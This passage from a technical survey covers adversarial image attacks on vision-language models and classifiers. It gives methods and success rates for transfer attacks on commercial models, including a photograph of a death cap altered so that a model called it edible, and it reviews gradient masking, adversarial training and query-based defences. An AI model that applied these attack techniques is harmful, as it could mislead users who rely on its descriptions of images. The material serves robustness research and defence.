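where f runs over several public encoders. The altered photograph still looks like x to a person, but its features resemble those of x_t. The 2024 scaling study attacked GPT-4o in a similar way.

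In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested this simple method against current products. They used ordinary PGD with random transformations, 15,000 steps and, in most tests, a perturbation budget of 8/255. They did not develop a new algorithm because they wanted a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

They attribute the transfer to low-level visual features that different encoders share. CLIP learns by matching pictures to their captions, so it needs features that distinguish one person or object from another. An encoder in a commercial model needs similar features to describe the same pictures. The encoders may represent these features differently, but an attack on the pixels can still transfer. Nobody outside the companies can compare the encoders directly, so the main evidence for this explanation is that the attacks work.

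To measure misidentification, Zhang and colleagues took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one to match each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. They then asked four models who was in each picture.

| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
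| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The second column also counts answers that name nobody, so it measures how well the attack hides a person's identity. Making the model name a chosen person was much harder, and success depended heavily on whether the two people shared attributes such as gender and race.

GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 aren't in the table because they refuse to identify people in photographs, but both misread other altered images. When Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of famous historical events to match the words "fake news", GPT 5.4 called the event fake in 67.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%, according to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, that judged the answers.

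Text in the picture makes the attack harder, probably because vision-language models recognize text well. For photographs of medicine boxes, the researchers had to raise the perturbation limit to 32/255, four times their usual value.

### A test on 15 models

Zhang and colleagues chose many of their images by hand. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 image pairs and 15 models from seven developers, with a budget of 16/255, in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, FRA-Attack, changes two parts of the method.

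A vision transformer splits an image into patches and computes features for each one. Neighbouring patches tend to have similar features, so an attacker who matches all of them gains little over matching the image as a whole. Yuan and colleagues match only the feature components that vary quickly from patch to patch, which carry more of the detail that identifies an object.

They also weaken the finest patterns in the gradient with respect to the pixels, which they regard as specific to the surrogate. They multiply each frequency component by (1 − d)^p, where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, and p sets how strongly the filter suppresses high frequencies. SimBA's success with low-frequency wave patterns also suggests that smooth changes are effective.

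In this test, the target model describes both the altered image and the image the attacker wanted it to see. GPT-4o rates how similar the two descriptions are. A rating above 0.5 counts as a success. FRA-Attack beat the best earlier method, M-Attack-V2, on every commercial model. Its largest reported gains were 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.0 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 without its extra target images, so they compared their attack with a weakened version.

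### Results from October 2026

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-Attack-V2. The paper's October version includes tests on GPT-6 and other recent models. At each step, the original M-Attack compares a random crop of the altered image with a random crop of the target image. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the gradients from two heavily overlapping crops were almost perpendicular. A vision transformer divides each crop into a fixed grid, so a shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch.

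They therefore average the gradients from K crops. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the crops' errors, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls to 19% of its original value. The attacker also matches the altered image to a few pictures similar to the target, so the result depends less on any single picture.

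Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, present an attack called VISTA. The attacker covers parts of the original photograph with grey squares and asks a vision-language model what the image shows. The attacker then puts more of the perturbation in regions that strongly affect the answers. The questions can go to an open model, which requires no queries to the target, or to the target itself, which takes 121 queries per image: three for each of 40 covered versions and one for the original.

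Both papers use 100 pairs of images and score success much as Yuan and colleagues do, but with a lower threshold of 0.3. The table gives success rates at three budgets. The VISTA figures are for the version that queries the target.

| Target | Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | M-Attack-V2 | 19% | 49% | 58% |
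| Grok 4.7 | M-Attack-V2 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | VISTA | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | VISTA | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VISTA | 1% | at most 5% | 70% |

M-Attack-V2 succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Zhao and colleagues tested only at a perturbation budget of 16/255. In their main results at that budget, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. Its success rate can vary by 8 to 18 points between runs. On 1,000 pairs, the rates were 53% on Astra and 61% on Luna. Adding two more encoders as surrogates raised the rate on Astra from 60% to 73%.

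The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised it to 0.5, VISTA's success rate fell from 97% to 69% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 0.7, the rates were 45% and 11%. Three people judged 300 of the answers and agreed with the automatic verdict 93.7% of the time, so most successes at 0.3 describe something like the target image. But the descriptions often miss part of it. In the main M-Attack-V2 test, only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions and 48% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's contained all the keywords for the target image.

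Without querying the target, VISTA succeeded on 93% of images for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the target raised these rates by only 4 to 6 points, which is too small a gain to be reliable with 100 images. Rate limits would therefore do little to stop this attack.

Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 96% of images on GPT-5 in one paper to 40% on GPT-6 Astra in the other, but rose from 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two papers used different surrogates and target images, which may explain some of the difference.

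JPEG compression also offers little protection, at least on older models. At a quality setting of 75, it lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and hardly changed it on Claude 3.7.

### Can people see these perturbations?

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe VISTA's images as visually indistinguishable from the originals and report a PSNR above 30 dB. PSNR doesn't measure what people notice, so it can't establish that the images are visually indistinguishable.

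Zhao and colleagues instead showed participants 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 unaltered ones, in random order, and asked them to label each image "perturbed" or "clean".

| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

If the changes had been invisible, participants would have flagged altered and clean images equally often. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, they flagged altered images 21 times as often as clean ones, and about 95% of their flags were correct. At 8/255, they flagged altered images four times as often, and about 80% of their flags were correct. So people could see some of the perturbations even at the smaller budget and without the originals for comparison.

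In a second study, ten participants each saw 40 altered images. They were told that exactly half were altered and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 84% of those from an older attack, AnyAttack. The result shows that M-Attack-V2's changes are less visible than AnyAttack's. Because participants had to pick half the images, the 32% doesn't measure how often people notice M-Attack-V2's changes.

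An attacker who needs to fool the model without alerting a careful viewer may do better with a smaller budget. If whether people flag an image is independent of whether it fools the model, 71% of the images would fool Grok 4.7 and go unflagged at 8/255, compared with 58% at 16/255. On GPT-6 Astra, the larger budget would still be better, but only by 39% to 32%.

### Would a real attacker bother?

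Apruzzese and colleagues objected in 2022 that real attackers use easier methods than computing gradients. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this, noting that a sticker or an unusual input often achieves the same goal even though people can notice it, and that adversarial examples have had little practical effect so far. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2018.

Zhang and colleagues reply that invisibility now matters for attacks on vision-language models, because someone who asks a chatbot about a photograph can see the photograph too. A sticker or an obvious edit would give the attack away, but an invisible perturbation gives the person no sign that the model is describing something other than what they see. In one demonstration, they altered a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, so that a model would identify it as an edible oyster mushroom. Grok then confirmed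 a post that recommended eating it.

The person asking the question normally has no original for comparison and isn't looking for tampering, so they would probably notice it less often than the 42% rate in the human test.

The attack also has limits that better perturbations can't remove. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker with complete control over what the model sees. Even this attacker succeeds only if an honest description of the false image misleads the person looking at the real one. If a user asks who died today, a model with access to the news won't name a living person just because that person's face appears in the picture.

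The reply therefore doesn't apply to everyone who might want to fool a classifier. Someone who only has to get past an automatic check can still use a simpler trick. But a person who relies on a model's answer may find that answer hard to check. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of one public figure to match another, Google's reverse image search also returned results about the wrong person.

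## Does a defence that stops one kind of attacker stop the other?

A defence that removes every adversarial example within the perturbation budget around an image stops both open-box and closed-box attackers. Many published defences turned out only to make these examples harder to find, so an attacker who searches in a different way may still find them.

### Defences that hide the gradient

An overconfident classifier can mask its gradient by accident, because its loss becomes too flat for PGD to follow, while other defences do so by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several forms of gradient masking.

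One cause is a processing step without a useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A value of 110 becomes 96, and so does 110.01, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. But the adversarial examples still exist. Raising the value from 110 to 114 makes it round to 128, which turns a change of 4 levels into one of 32.

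Randomness has a similar effect. If a service resizes each image by a random amount, the attacker computes the gradient for one random size, but the service will probably use another. A very long computation can also make the gradient less useful. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to edit the image pixel by pixel until it looks more typical, and the gradient may vanish or explode when the attacker backpropagates through all those edits.

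An attacker with the whole model can get past each of these obstacles. For steps without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let q be the rounding step and f the classifier behind it. The attacker computes f(q(x)) exactly, but pretends that q returns x unchanged when calculating the gradient:

∇f(q(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point q(x)

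This works because q(x) is close to x. If a step changes the form of the input, the attacker needs a smooth substitute for that step. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1, so the attacker replaces the jump with a ramp when computing the gradient but keeps the real encoding in the forward pass. Using the ramp in the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker. Because the gradient is only approximate, BPDA often takes more steps than an ordinary attack.

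Against a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over k fresh random draws t₁, …, t_k:

(1/k) Σ ∇L(t_i(x), y)

Averaging k independent draws shrinks the typical error by a factor of √k, because the individual errors partly cancel. With k = 10, which Athalye and colleagues used against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, the error falls to about a third of that from a single draw.

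An attacker can defeat a randomised defence by sampling its random choices, without covering them all. One defence resized a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of these and dismissed a wider attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead drew new combinations at every step of their attack and reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

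"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The table gives four examples.

| Defence (2018) | Obstacle | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
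| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | No derivative | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar methods, ImageNet | No derivative, randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 46% | 9% |

### When the weaker attacker does better

Thermometer encoding showed signs of a masked gradient before anyone broke it. The designers' own open-box attack left the classifier with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples transferred from another model left it with 67%. An open-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run the closed-box attack, so a good open-box attack must do at least as well. One that does worse has missed adversarial examples that exist, probably because the gradient is masked.

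Athalye and colleagues list four other signs:

- a single-step attack beats an iterated one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success, although it could replace the whole picture;
- random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

These signs can reveal masking but can't rule it out, because some masked gradients show none of the five. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add noise to the network.

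A more reliable test is an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Standard attacks can fail against a defence even when it hasn't made the classifier any more robust. According to NIST (2025), adaptive attacks in later work defeated 13 more defences. Other researchers bypassed ten methods that try to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly, and NIST reports that detection has proved as difficult as defence.

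Evaluators should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 70. Each leaves 60% accuracy on its own, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 70 images, so the robust accuracy is at most 30%.

AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks from 2020, counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. These are two versions of APGD with different losses, a gradient-based attack called FAB that searches for the smallest perturbation, and Square Attack. Square Attack needs no gradient, so if it succeeds on many images where the other three fail, the defence is probably masking its gradients. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack so that designers can't choose weak attacks for their own defences. But AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defence, so its result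 is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

### Can language models do the adapting?

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, so researchers have tried giving the work to AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the code of 75 defences and asked for programs that break them. The team found 51 of the defences, all research implementations, by searching ten years of papers. The other 24 were tidy rewrites from a Google self-study course. A defence counted as broken if the attack cut its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

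The best agent on research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research-code defences (about 21%) and 13 of the 24 course exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but only 6 or 9 of the research-code defences (the paper gives both figures). Attacking one defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 50 cents. More capable models have since replaced both models, so these results are out of date.

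The agent had to work through four stages, and the number of research defences that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each one shows where it failed:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Run FGSM successfully | 13 |
| Run PGD successfully | 11 |

Many failures came from ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Masked gradients also stopped the agents. Nearly all the failures at the second stage involved a step without an obvious smooth substitute, and when the gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a remedy. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks that don't use gradients can break many of these defences, so an agent might do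 better by skipping the open-box attack.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the problem the open-box attacker solves, and the outer minimum is the usual training problem. In practice, the training program alternates between them, running PGD on a batch of images with the current weights and then adjusting the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly.

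If adversarial training succeeds, the classifier gives the right label throughout the region around an image, so no attacker can find an adversarial example there, whether they have the weights or only scores, labels or a surrogate model. Adversarial training was one of the two ICLR defences that didn't rely on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, consistent with the original claim. Larger networks and more training data have since raised the best results considerably.

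Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. In the same comparison, adversarial training kept about 50% accuracy without the encoding and 30% with it. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded classifier had trained against a weak attack and couldn't resist a stronger one.

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image needs about eleven gradient evaluations per training step instead of one. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the same wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, and adds that robustness can also conflict with fairness. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations also gives only limited robustness to changes measured by other norms.

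Adversarial training protects against query attacks about as well as against open-box ones. In the small 2026 test of RIBA, the score-based attack fooled an adversarially trained classifier exactly as often as PGD did.

Transfer attacks are harder to judge. The table gives success rates from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The attacks get stronger from left to right.

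| Target | Iterated FGSM | MI-FGSM | Variance tuning | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, no defence | 36.5% | 57.9% | 70.8% | 84.6% |
| Adversarially trained model | 39.7% | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.7% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| HGD (removes noise first) | 5.9% | 17.9% | 47.5% | 73.6% |
| NRP (removes noise first) | 42.3% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| DiffPure (removes noise first) | 8.7% | 13.3% | 22.9% | 41.3% |

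HGD looks like the best defence against iterated FGSM but is one of the worst against GRA, so a weak transfer attack is a poor test of a defence. The adversarially trained model's error rate changes little with the choice of attack. If most of its 39.7% error rate comes from ordinary errors, as seems likely, the strongest attack added only about ten percentage points.

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained targets lose far more accuracy to examples made on adversarially trained surrogates than to examples made on ordinary ones. Adversarial training therefore lowers the success of transfer attacks, but by less than tests with ordinary surrogates suggest.

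Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead of a test. The classifier labels many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed length is 1.16. It holds against every attacker, including those with attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it is short. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by 8 levels has a length of 12.2, more than ten times as much. NIST names smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as the three classes of defence that have proved resilient.

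### Defences aimed at queries

Operators of online services can also interfere with the attacker's queries without changing the classifier. The simplest way is to return a label without scores. The attacker must then use a label-only method, which may need many more queries for a targeted attack but often needs only a few hundred for an untargeted one.

A service that has to return scores can make them less informative. One method, Random Noise Defense (RND), adds a little noise to each image before classification. The attacker then can't tell whether a small drop in a score came from their latest change to the image or from the noise. But the noise also causes mistakes on ordinary images, and the attacker can reduce its effect by averaging several answers.

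Other methods alter the scores after classification and keep the predicted label. In the simplest version of a 2022 defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), the service replaces the margin M between the top two logits with

M′ = 2⌊M/τ⌋τ + τ − M

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 8 becomes 10 and a true margin of 7 becomes 11. The attacker is trying to reduce the margin, so a change that helps seems to hurt, and the attacker undoes it.

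An attacker who knows about this defence can keep the changes that seem to make the attack worse. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this, but Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got round it by switching direction whenever the attack stalled.

Their own defence, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), cuts each interval of length τ into narrow strips. In alternate strips, the reported margin rises with the true one, and in the strips between them it falls. If b is the lower end of the interval, the service reports one of two values:

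high: b + hτ + (1 − h)(M − b)

low: b + hτ − h(M − b)

With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 9.9 is in a "high" strip and the service reports 10.53. A change that lowers the margin to 9.8 reaches a "low" strip, where the service reports 6.66, so the attacker keeps the change. The attacker is then stuck, because true margins of 9.7 and 9.1 are reported as 10.39 and 6.87, so both improvements look worse than 6.66. Only a jump to a true margin below 6 is certain to look like progress. Reversing direction doesn't help, because the attacker then gets stuck in the "high" strips.

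Fu and colleagues tested the defences with Square Attack and three adapted versions of it. One version switched direction, and the other two sometimes accepted changes that seemed to weaken the attack. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with RegNet-Y, a convolutional network. The attacker had a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 2,500 queries.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Plain Square Attack | Lowest accuracy under any version |
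|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| RND, stronger setting | 95.7% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA, simple version | 100% | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, later version | 100% | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| DLD | 100% | 76.4% | 66.3% |

The simple AAA seemed the strongest defence until the attacker adapted, when it became the weakest. DLD lost about ten points against adapted attacks, but its designers chose those attacks, and other attackers may find better ones.

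Gradient Confusion, another defence, replaces the fixed formula with a calculation for each image. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) compute the true gradient of the margin between the top two scores, then look for altered scores whose margin has a gradient pointing as far away from the true one as possible. The altered scores must keep the same predicted label and stay within a limit on the total change.

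On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, this defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71%. The attacks that still succeeded took an average of only 11 queries, so most of them probably succeeded during the opening stripes and first few squares, before misleading scores could hinder the search much.

The gradient directions are less confused than the name suggests. On ten ImageNet photographs, the angle θ between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores ranged from about 25° to 84°, and was often near 50°. The probability that the two gradients give opposite signs for the effect of a small random step is θ/180°, or 28% at 50°. An attacker would then judge 72% of such steps correctly and should still make progress. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't prove why the defence works.

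They also tried two adapted attacks on a vision transformer. These succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of images, while the plain ℓ∞ Square Attack had succeeded on 33.83%. Since both did worse than the plain attack, neither is a hard test of the defence. One of them averages the answers to repeated queries, which can't help here because Gradient Confusion gives the same answer every time.

This protection distorts the scores that users receive. On ImageNet, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 per image on average, the same total as lowering one score from 0.90 to 0.61 and adding the difference to other labels. Each answer also takes about 15% longer to compute.

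The two new defences never change the predicted label, so they don't affect an attacker who reads only labels, as Fu and colleagues say of their own method. The label-only attack RayS, for example, would need the same number of queries whether or not the scores were altered. DLD's 66.3% accuracy therefore probably overstates its protection against an attacker who can choose between scores and labels.

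### Detecting an attack in progress

Query attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. In stateful detection, the service stores a compact record of each query and compares new queries with the stored records. Blacklight, one such system, converts parts of each image into short codes called hashes and looks for earlier queries that share many of them. If it finds a match, the service can reject the image or suspend the account.

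Detecting similar queries works against both label-only and score-based attacks, because it doesn't depend on which outputs the attacker sees. Adapted attacks have weakened several of these systems, for example by making successive queries look less alike. An attack that needs few queries can also succeed before the detector reacts. Square Attack needed a median of only 31 queries on Inception v3, so a detector that requires 50 similar images would miss most of its successes there.

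None of these defences works against a transfer attack, because the attacker doesn't read the target's scores while making the adversarial example and may submit only one image. Defences that alter scores also leave the label unchanged, so the OPS examples that fooled VGG-16 almost every time would fool it just as often behind Dashed Line Defense or Gradient Confusion.

Robustness to query attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness to transfer attacks. Acharya and colleagues found that ballot classifiers with high robustness to direct closed-box attacks still misclassified adversarial examples made on other models. The reverse can also happen. Query attacks fooled their vision transformer about half the time at a budget of 16/255, but it correctly classified every example made at the same budget on a surrogate that the attacker had trained on the transformer's labels.

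### What secrecy of the weights buys

Keeping the weights secret protects a classifier very little against an attacker who can query it freely and read its scores. In tests by Javeri and colleagues, Square Attack fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on 99.38% of images, using an average of 112 queries, and an undefended ResNet-50 on 99.47% of ImageNet photographs, using an average of 134. Even if an open-box attacker succeeded every time, secrecy would have protected less than one image in a hundred. At Google's 2019 price, the ImageNet attack would have cost about 20 cents per photograph.

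Secrecy protects a classifier more when the attacker wants a particular label and sees no scores. In that setting, even the best label-only attack in the 2023 survey failed about 80% of the time after 10,000 queries.

If the attacker can't query the model, the benefit of secrecy depends on the attacker's skill. With the same surrogate and budget, MI-FGSM rarely fooled a vision transformer, while OPS fooled it about nine times in ten. A defender who tested only MI-FGSM would think secrecy had stopped most attempts.

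Keeping the weights of an adversarially trained classifier secret mainly increases the number of queries an attacker needs, since an attacker who has the weights may find few additional adversarial examples. Secrecy is essential for a classifier that relies on altered scores or query detection, because the underlying network is an ordinary one and anyone who obtains its weights can run PGD on it without sending a query.

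Operators can't always rely on secrecy. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing claim of robustness should at least cover attackers who know the architecture and training method and can send queries. US voting standards forbid manufacturers to make their specifications proprietary. How this applies to machine learning is not yet settled, but some researchers have taken it to mean that attackers could obtain the weights of a ballot classifier.
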